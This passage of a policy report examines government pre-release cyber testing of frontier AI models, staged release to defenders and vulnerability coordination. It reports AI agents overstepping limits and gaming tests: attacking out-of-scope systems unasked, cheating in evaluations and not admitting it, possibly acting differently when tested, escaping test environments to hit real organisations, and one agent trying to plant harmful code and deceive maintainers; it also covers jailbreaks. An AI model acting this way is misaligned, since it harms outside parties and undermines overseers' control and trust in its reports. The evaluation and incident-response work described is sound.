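The commercial cost of waiting depends on how long a developer would otherwise stay ahead of its rivals. If, for illustration, the lead changed hands every seven weeks, a 30-day wait might seem to take up about three-fifths of a developer's time in the lead. The 14 days that industry wanted would take up two-sevenths, and the 90 days in the May draft would last almost twice as long as the lead itself.

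This overstates the loss if rivals also have to wait. Suppose one company plans to release a model on 1 January and a competitor plans to release a better one on 19 February. If both wait 30 days, the first company's seven-week lead starts later but is no shorter. It loses ground to developers that do not wait, namely makers of open models, Chinese companies and any closed developer whose model falls below the threshold. In The Standard's report, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, makes the related complaint that a voluntary framework covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

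The wait may also overlap with work that the developer has to do anyway. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledges that the company's safety requirements slow its releases. If officials test a model while its developer is still running internal checks, the additional delay could be a few days. The delay would be closer to the full month if officials insisted on testing a finished version, which they have reason to do because results from an early version may not hold for the released one.

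The window also delays defenders, because it comes before partners get the model. A bank that could use the new model to find holes in its own systems has to wait while officials test it. If a foreign developer releases a similarly capable model in those weeks, attackers may find the holes first. Officials could reduce this risk by using less than the full 30 days, particularly for a model that differs little from one they have already tested.

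How much testers can do in a month depends mainly on what they have already prepared. UK AISI needed months to build its hardest simulated attack, which a model solved in hours. A government with its tests ready could run them many times in 30 days, vary the model's tools and have experts go through the failures. The testers' trouble with o1 showed that such checks are necessary. Officials would probably run out of time if they had to devise a test for an unfamiliar skill after the model arrived. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, so the agencies have to prepare without new money.

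The developer also needs time to act on the results. It can patch some flaws within a day, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent, but rebuilding safeguards may take weeks. If testers report only at the end of the window, the developer must either postpone the partners' release or go ahead with a known weakness. Thirty days seems reasonable if officials report serious findings as they arise. A 14-day window would leave little time for repairs. A 90-day window would allow more thorough work, but it would also give developers a strong incentive to stay out of the scheme, which is voluntary.

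In practice, developers may not feel free to skip the review. Ramkumar reports that industry executives have said bypassing it would be risky, especially if someone raised safety concerns afterwards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) both argue that the scheme already works as a licensing regime. They cite the export controls on Anthropic and the decision by OpenAI in June to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The limited launch lasted about two weeks, less than the 30 days in the order, but OpenAI could not have known that in advance. A company can plan for a month's delay more easily than for one with no fixed end.

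## How testers measure cyber capability and build a risk map

Testers do much the same work whether they have a model for two weeks or a month. They choose the attacks that worry them, measure what the model can do without its safeguards, and test the safeguards separately. They then compare the model with what attackers already have, judge who would gain from it, and report their findings. Governments have published a lot about what models can do, less about how well safeguards hold, and very little about who would gain from them.

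### From a threat to a report

A threat scenario names an attacker, a target and the harm to expect. For example, a small criminal gang might want to shut down a hospital's records. Testers start with these scenarios because different attackers need different kinds of help. A gang that buys stolen passwords does not need a model to get into the hospital's network, but may need one to find its way around inside. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, describes how this kind of risk modelling led UK AISI to move from adapting public hacking puzzles to building its own simulated networks. Developers also have to decide which capabilities matter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that all its member firms treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that thresholds for them can be hard to set and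 judge.

Testers then switch off as many safeguards as they can, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Some safeguards usually remain. In July 2026 CAISI compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with several American models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the filters around Mythos Preview, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were off, but the refusals each model had learned in training were active. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove those refusals, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

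CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 openly malicious requests, asked both plainly and with published jailbreaks, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then gave it ten practical tasks in writing exploits, which are programs that use a vulnerability to attack a system, and it refused none. The safeguards therefore offered little protection against someone who does not state a malicious purpose.

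For better-protected models, testers can measure how long the safeguards hold. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time UK AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The experts still found a way around every system they tested. A delay of several hours would deter a casual user but is unlikely to deter a team funded by a foreign government.

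The comparison with existing tools matters because a model adds little danger if attackers can already download something as good. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that the finding does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jump in capability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, a capability that a developer restricts could be free to download about seven months later.

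Judging who would gain requires knowledge of the attackers as well as the model. Testers' first judgement of a finding can also be wrong. According to OpenAI, CAISI initially thought the two flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers, but further analysis produced a working attack that succeeded about half the time. Testers therefore do best to report early and revise. They may be unable to share the secret part of a finding, but they can sometimes pass on a usable extract, as NNSA did with the indicators for the nuclear classifier.

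### Isolated tasks, simulated networks and human trials

The easiest tests to run are isolated tasks, often called capture-the-flag challenges. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a vulnerable system, and the model passes if it retrieves the flag. A computer can mark hundreds of attempts, so results are easy to compare across models. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time and leave out the long sequence of decisions in a real attack.

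A model can also pass a test without having the skill, by looking up the answer or having been trained on it. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge by looking up the answer online. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit writing. The company suspected that some answers had been in the training data, so it built a private version from 20 newer flaws. Astra did well on these too, and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

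When a test gives credit for partial progress, a model can score points without completing an attack. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and counts milestones on the way to a full attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32 per cent but did not reach the most serious milestone, being able to run any code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The best models reached it for 20 flaws on average.

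CAISI combines results from many tests with item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). On CAISI's published scale, a model rated 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-rated model solves a task half the time, the higher-rated one should solve it about 91 per cent of the time.

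A single rating is convenient but can hide what an official needs to know. In CAISI's July results, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were nearly level on ExploitBench, at 40.7 and 38.1 per cent. On a set of capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 led 70.5 to 48.4. A utility worried about only one of these skills would learn little from a model's average score across both tests.

Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, test whether a model can combine its skills. The model starts with access to a network of imitation company computers and has to reach a goal many steps away. Ranges take months to build and are usually tidier than real networks, with no staff to click on a malicious link or notice suspicious activity. Irregular, a private evaluator, tries to make its tests more realistic by using current commercial products with no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved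 63 per cent of the easy challenges of this kind, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In a trial with human users, researchers randomly give some volunteers the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how many in each group complete a task. The difference, called uplift, is the most direct evidence of who would gain from the model. But these trials are expensive, and slow enough that a better model may be out before the results are in. The volunteers are also not criminals, and researchers can ask them to attack only harmless stand-ins. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that UK AISI did not measure help to human attackers in its December 2026 test.

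### Three successes in ten and six in ten

UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Each run is limited to 100 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

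In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6. UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this checkpoint finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Kimi K3 finished 1 of 10 in July.

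| Model | Runs finished | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Kimi K3, July | 1 of 10 | 0.3 to 45% |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate, so the intervals are wide. For 3 successes in 10, the lower limit is the success rate at which a model would succeed in three or more runs only 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which it would succeed in three or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success.

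The intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints overlap widely, but overlap alone does not prove that two results are compatible, so it is better to test the difference directly. The checkpoints finished nine of 20 runs between them, split three and six. If they were equally capable, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 37 per cent of the time. The runs on this range therefore do not establish that the newer checkpoint was better than the older one or than GPT-5.5.

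The newer checkpoint also finished UK AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which is further evidence of improvement because the earlier one had never finished it. More runs would have helped. Testers would need about 42 runs of each model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on a harder range cost $168, so 42 would cost about $7,000. At that price, testers with limited access would probably run out of time before they ran out of money.

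### The harder range of December 2026

That harder range is Zero Energy, which two OpenAI models solved in December. UK AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps and did not deliberately include a route for an attacker to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

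The small number of runs matters less here because the models' results differ so much. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent. But even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only two attempts and failed both, the chance that both failures in those 14 runs would be Sol's is just 1 in 91 if the two models were equally capable.

A set-up error makes the result less impressive, because it gave the models more access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended, though they still had no login credentials. The runs therefore show what the models can do once they are partly inside a network, but are much weaker evidence of whether they could have got in. UK AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

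### Attacks that nobody requested

Most cyber tests measure what a model can do when told to attack. In September UK AISI published results on whether models attack without being asked. It placed them in a simulated security test and recorded whether they attacked software outside the test's scope. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's cyber filters were off, and no attack reached a live system.

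Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which the model sometimes treated as approval, so this ambiguity may account for part of the 29.2 per cent. But when UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked others.

Models also break rules in ordinary capability tests. UK AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, meaning it took a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. Testers who look only at the final score may count some of these runs as skill. They also cannot rely on asking the model whether it cheated, since models often failed to admit it.

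### A small risk map

The published results are enough to begin a risk map for four models. "Empty" means that the evaluations in the last column give no result for that cell.

| Model | Capability with filters off | How well safeguards hold | Who would gain | What is exposed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Reached step 11 of 32 on average in The Last Ones | Refused most openly malicious requests, but no exploit-writing task | Empty | Empty | CAISI; UK AISI and CAISI |
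| Kimi K3 | Finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs | Did not prevent exploit writing or simulated attacks | Empty | Small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered; number empty | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs | Empty | Empty | Small, undefended networks that an attacker has already entered; number empty | AISI |
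| GPT-6 Astra | Finished Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs | Empty | Empty | Some better-protected networks, under test conditions; number empty | Help Net Security; Mathur |

Developers' own claims could fill some of the gaps, but not very well. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when it acts as an agent. The examples given are violence and fraud, so an official deciding about cyber risk would want an outsider to test how the model responds to requests for help with hacking.

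The column on who would gain is empty in every row, but a model's availability gives some indication. Once Kimi K3's weights are public, no company can cut off a user who misuses it, whereas Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Kimi K3 could therefore be more useful to a criminal gang than Mythos Preview, even though it did much worse in the test.

A success rate of one in ten may also be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If Kimi K3's true rate were 10 per cent and its runs were independent, ten attempts would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. But on a real network, the first few failures might alert the defenders.

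To fill in the exposure column, a government would have to count the hospitals or utilities with networks like the simulated ones. The NSA's classified benchmark may also provide more detailed capability results, but outsiders cannot tell. A map organised around who would misuse a model has no obvious place for Astra's unrequested attacks, which involved no malicious user.

### Why a score is not a risk

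The Last Ones had no defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security staff or incident response. UK AISI had also turned off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warning against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The result also was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

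Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many that businesses use. It had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that accumulate in a large organisation. But it also lacked the cloud services that most organisations now rely on, so it is hard to say how well a model's success there would carry over to real networks.

Cost affects how many people could use a capability. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of $429 and 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed $168 and 15.4 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. These costs cover only the model's computation. A criminal would also have to get round the safeguards, enter the network and avoid detection. Two models with equal success rates could still pose quite different risks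 if one cost a tenth as much to run.

Tests also become too easy. UK AISI estimates how long human experts would need for each of its isolated tasks, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. But only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that UK AISI could not calculate the task length. When a model solves every task, the results cannot show how far its ability exceeds the level tested.

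Harder tests stay unsolved for less time than their designers expect. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but it was solved at first use. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI now describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

Models that recognise a test may behave differently in it. A model might hide an ability, which would make the test understate the risk, or act more recklessly than it would in real use, which would make the test overstate it. UK AISI calls this possibility the main limitation of its September results. AISI also reported that, in April, an open-source agent inside one of its closed test environments identified the organisation running it, despite countermeasures.

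Researchers can make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated work that none of the models examined could reliably tell from records of real use, though it still lists models' awareness of being tested among its limitations. The study also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and office work is probably easier to imitate convincingly than a whole company network.

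A model can also become more capable after testing. The developer may release a later checkpoint, as with Mythos Preview, and users may give the model better tools or more computation. On The Last Ones, performance was still rising when models reached the 100-million-token limit. Officials would therefore need to test again when the version or the amount of computation changes much.

### When tests reached real systems

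In July 2026, cyber testing itself caused or nearly caused harm. OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cyber evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during its own evaluations because someone had mistakenly left an outside test environment connected to the internet. UK AISI and a private cybersecurity tester then reported incidents of their own, according to CyberScoop.

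UK AISI's incident occurred while it was testing seven models over 122 runs to compare two ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unauthorised actions by the agents, all on the live internet, in ten of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code. UK AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, stopped the runs within about an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm.

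Two of the 19 actions came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (about 3 per cent), and the other 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21 per cent). The runs were not independent, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used. It would therefore be wrong to calculate intervals for these rates as for The Last Ones.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It wanted them to be able to download tools as a human attacker would, and it had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. OpenAI adds that the instructions did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that the task could not be solved within the rules. Willison, a software developer, was not at all surprised by the outcome, given the open connection and missing filters. His criticism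 of the set-up is fair, but UK AISI's explanation is also believable. It says that earlier models had not behaved this way and that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved.

UK AISI has since promised tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It ran Zero Energy without internet access, which is much safer but makes the test less like a real attack, since a criminal's model could look things up and download new tools.

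On 16 October NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten practices for such incidents. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and draw partly on CAISSI's experience of testing models. They define a control incident as an AI agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or security measures, including implicit ones. Because implicit rules count, UK AISI's incident seems to qualify even though nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. If an attacker hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the agent's actions do not count as uninstructed. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

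The National Law Review reports that the agencies advise organisations to expect that agents will find mistakes in the set-up, to allow connections only to approved addresses and to keep agents away from the systems that monitor them. After an incident, organisations should preserve the evidence, look for similar behaviour in other agents and check that the new controls would have caught the problem before restarting. They should also tell anyone whose systems an agent has compromised. Restricting connections to approved addresses and monitoring the agents live would probably have stopped most of what happened in UK AISI's July runs.

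The practices are voluntary, though The National Law Review expects them to become a standard for judging whether a company acted reasonably. They call for organisations to meet existing legal reporting duties and to voluntarily share other incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and NSA. An evaluator that stops an agent just before it reaches a real network may therefore have no duty to tell anyone, and other testers could repeat the mistake.

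## Early release to defenders and the repair of weaknesses

Testing can show that a model is good at finding flaws in software, but somebody still has to repair them. In a staged release, a developer gives the model first to people who can make repairs, such as the makers of operating systems and browsers, and to everyone else later. The first group uses it to find and fix flaws in their own products. They have to finish before attackers get an equally good tool. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models, which suggests that they have little time.

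### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Billions of devices use wolfSSL, a free library of encryption code. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found a flaw in the library and built a working attack. The flaw let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents a device checks to confirm that a website belongs to, for example, a bank. A fake bank site could therefore have passed the check. wolfSSL's maintainers have since patched the flaw.

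A flaw that a model reports may not be real, so someone has to validate it. An outside security firm usually reproduces the attack, judges how serious the flaw is and writes a report, which goes privately to the maintainers. They then write and test a patch, which took two weeks on average for the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. But patching a library such as wolfSSL does not protect devices that still run the old version. Each manufacturer that built the library into a product has to issue an update, and each owner has to install it.

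Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), Anthropic normally discloses a flaw after 90 days, or once a patch is out if that is sooner, but withholds the full technical details for 45 days after the patch. If attackers are already using a critical flaw, it aims for a patch or a temporary defence within seven days. If a maintainer has not replied after 30 days, Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator.

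Suppose a maintainer receives a report of a flaw on 1 June and takes the average two weeks to patch it. The patch appears on 15 June and the full details on 30 July. According to the Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, organisations usually take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws. A company that takes 60 days would install the patch on 14 August, 15 days after attackers could read how the flaw works.

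Attackers may not need the details, because they can work out what changed by comparing the old code with the new. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes a flaw in remote-access software that an AI agent discovered. Google's researchers saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure and five more within a week. Exploitation is still unusual, and Google observed attacks on only 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026.

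### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to members of a new programme, Project Glasswing. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) accepted the company's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks among the first partners. There were about 50 partners in all.

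Anthropic had also told US agencies, including CISA and CAISI, about the model, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The company offered to help officials evaluate Mythos, but it was unclear whether they had accepted. There seems to be no public information on how much detail the agencies received or how long before the launch they received it.

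In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many work in power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect over 100 million people. Anthropic had worked with the US government, among others, before the expansion.

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported in October that the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some partners. Outsiders cannot check either number, and no matching count of repairs appears to be public. A few partners have given their own repair counts. Mozilla, for instance, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

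More is known about open-source software, because Anthropic scans it directly and publishes running totals of reports and patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the early figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
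| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The longest queue is for validation. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws, about one in six, and confirmed 94 per cent of them as real. To save time, Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Maintainers had answered 3,635 of all the reports and patched about one reported flaw in eight. Some of the other reports were only days old, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

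Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code are much faster. Business customers used Anthropic's scanning product to patch over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, where repairs are slower.

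Anthropic's two published counts of repaired flaws are hard to reconcile. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found 217 repaired flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, compared with 629 in its headline total. In September VulnCheck had counted 202 in the ledger, when the headline total was 421. The ledger may lag because Anthropic reveals a finding's details only when its disclosure period ends, but it gained only 15 repairs in two months while the headline total gained 208.

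Garrity also found that 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were duplicates and that Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered three of its totals in November after finding duplicates. The 94 per cent confirmation rate still includes duplicates, along with real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix.

The rate is also weak evidence about the unchecked reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports and examined 34. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that six were minor. One project cannot establish an overall error rate, but his experience shows how direct reporting leaves maintainers, rather than Anthropic, to validate the reports.

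ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic relaxed its confidentiality agreements in May so that partners could warn others about flaws they had found. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) objects that Anthropic still asks the public to trust it without seeing the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, restricting Mythos kept less from attackers than Anthropic supposed. UK AISI's tests do not settle this, because they measured whether models could carry out a whole attack, not how well they find flaws.

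### GPT-6 Astra: most of the model for everyone

OpenAI restricted some functions of GPT-6 Astra and released the rest. According to its launch announcement, it began giving the model to selected organisations on 3 September 2026 and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

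This arrangement restricts ordinary customers much less than the one for Mythos Preview, which nobody outside the programme could use at all. But it relies on the filters, and a criminal who jailbreaks the public version of Astra may reach some of the blocked functions. UK AISI has found jailbreaks for every system it has tested. To misuse Mythos Preview, a criminal would first have needed access through a partner.

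Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach of giving the public filtered models and vetted users fewer restrictions. Its programme of October 2026 has three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply. The second adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own or a client's systems. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic and the US government vet the group's members together.

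### The government clearinghouse

When dozens of companies scan the same software library with similar models, its maintainers can receive dozens of reports of one flaw. To address this problem, Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the scanning, check the findings, and decide which repairs should come first and how to distribute them.

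The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, quotes an official as saying that engineers from industry and government would sort the flaws and fix them. The official would not name the companies involved. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to repair anything. The administration had not said who would run it day to day or how it would protect the data.

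Senator Mark Warner had already objected that a purely voluntary scheme would endanger the banking system and national security. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the order as a good balance between innovation and safety. Companies also had a legal reason for caution, because the main law protecting those that share information about cyber threats was due to expire on 30 September, eleven weeks after the launch.

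The White House does not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has checked or repaired. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That help would be useful because the number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, far more than a hospital's IT staff could assess, and attackers use very few of them.

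### When the government could use the flaw itself

A clearinghouse collects unrepaired flaws in one place, including some that the NSA's offensive staff would find valuable. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. After someone leaked the NSA's tool for exploiting that flaw, others used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

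American officials decide whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a charter that the White House published in November 2017. ("Equities" are the interests that agencies have at stake.) An agency that has a newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends whether to tell the vendor. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Those with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If any object, the agencies have seven more business days to try to reach agreement.

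If agencies cannot agree on whether to tell a vendor about a flaw in its product, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which has members from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, the Treasury, Homeland Security and the CIA. Members consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, what harm it could do and how much intelligence it could yield. If they cannot agree, the board decides by majority vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. Officials aim to tell the vendor within seven business days of a decision to disclose, and the board reviews undisclosed flaws each year.

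The charter allows exceptions for sensitive operations and for flaws covered by a confidentiality agreement, for example with a foreign government or a private seller. Agencies report these cases to the board's chair outside the ordinary process. It is unclear whether they could do the same with a flaw found using a developer's unreleased model.

The process may also be too slow for the number of flaws AI can find. American intelligence officials reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through it in 2023, but did not say how many it kept secret. Anthropic reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers in under a year. If the NSA used Mythos to find flaws on that scale, a board that weighs them one at a time could not keep up, and every flaw waiting for a decision would remain unrepaired.

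Chinese regulations in force since September 2021 require a vendor to report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a repair is available, or send an undisclosed one abroad to anyone except the product's maker. The Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traced how vendors' reports can reach China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the regulations were probably one reason Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, although it could not show that any particular attack began with a vendor's report.

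The rule could weaken a staged release run from the United States. A Glasswing partner that does business in China might have to tell the Chinese government about a flaw within two days, well before the average patch is ready. It is uncertain how far the rule applies to products developed outside China.

Gold Eagle is voluntary, which makes it very different from the Chinese system, but it could also give a government with its own hackers information about flaws that vendors have not yet repaired. A published rule that the NSA may use these reports only for defence would give companies more reason to take part. The NSA would give up little by accepting the rule, because companies that distrust Gold Eagle can decline to join.

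### Meltdown and Spectre: a secret kept by companies

Companies can avoid this conflict by not telling any government, as they did with Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors. To save time, a processor starts work that it may not need, then discards any unneeded results. The discarded work left traces that a malicious program could use to reconstruct passwords and other data it had no permission to read. Nearly every modern computer had at least one of the flaws.

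Google's researchers reported the flaws to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and others joined the repair work, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed odd changes to Linux, an operating system whose developers work in public, so the companies had to publish on 3 January instead, after an embargo of about seven months.

US-CERT, then the government's cyber warning team, learned of the flaws from the public announcement. So did many smaller cloud companies, which had to protect their customers in a hurry. Another team, at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps coordinate repairs, first advised people to replace their processors but soon withdrew the advice.

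American officials objected that they had been unable to prepare their own systems. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Intel had told two Chinese companies, Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. At a Senate hearing in July 2018, Senator Bill Nelson said it was likely that the Chinese government had known about the flaws first. There was no public evidence that it had known about them or used them.

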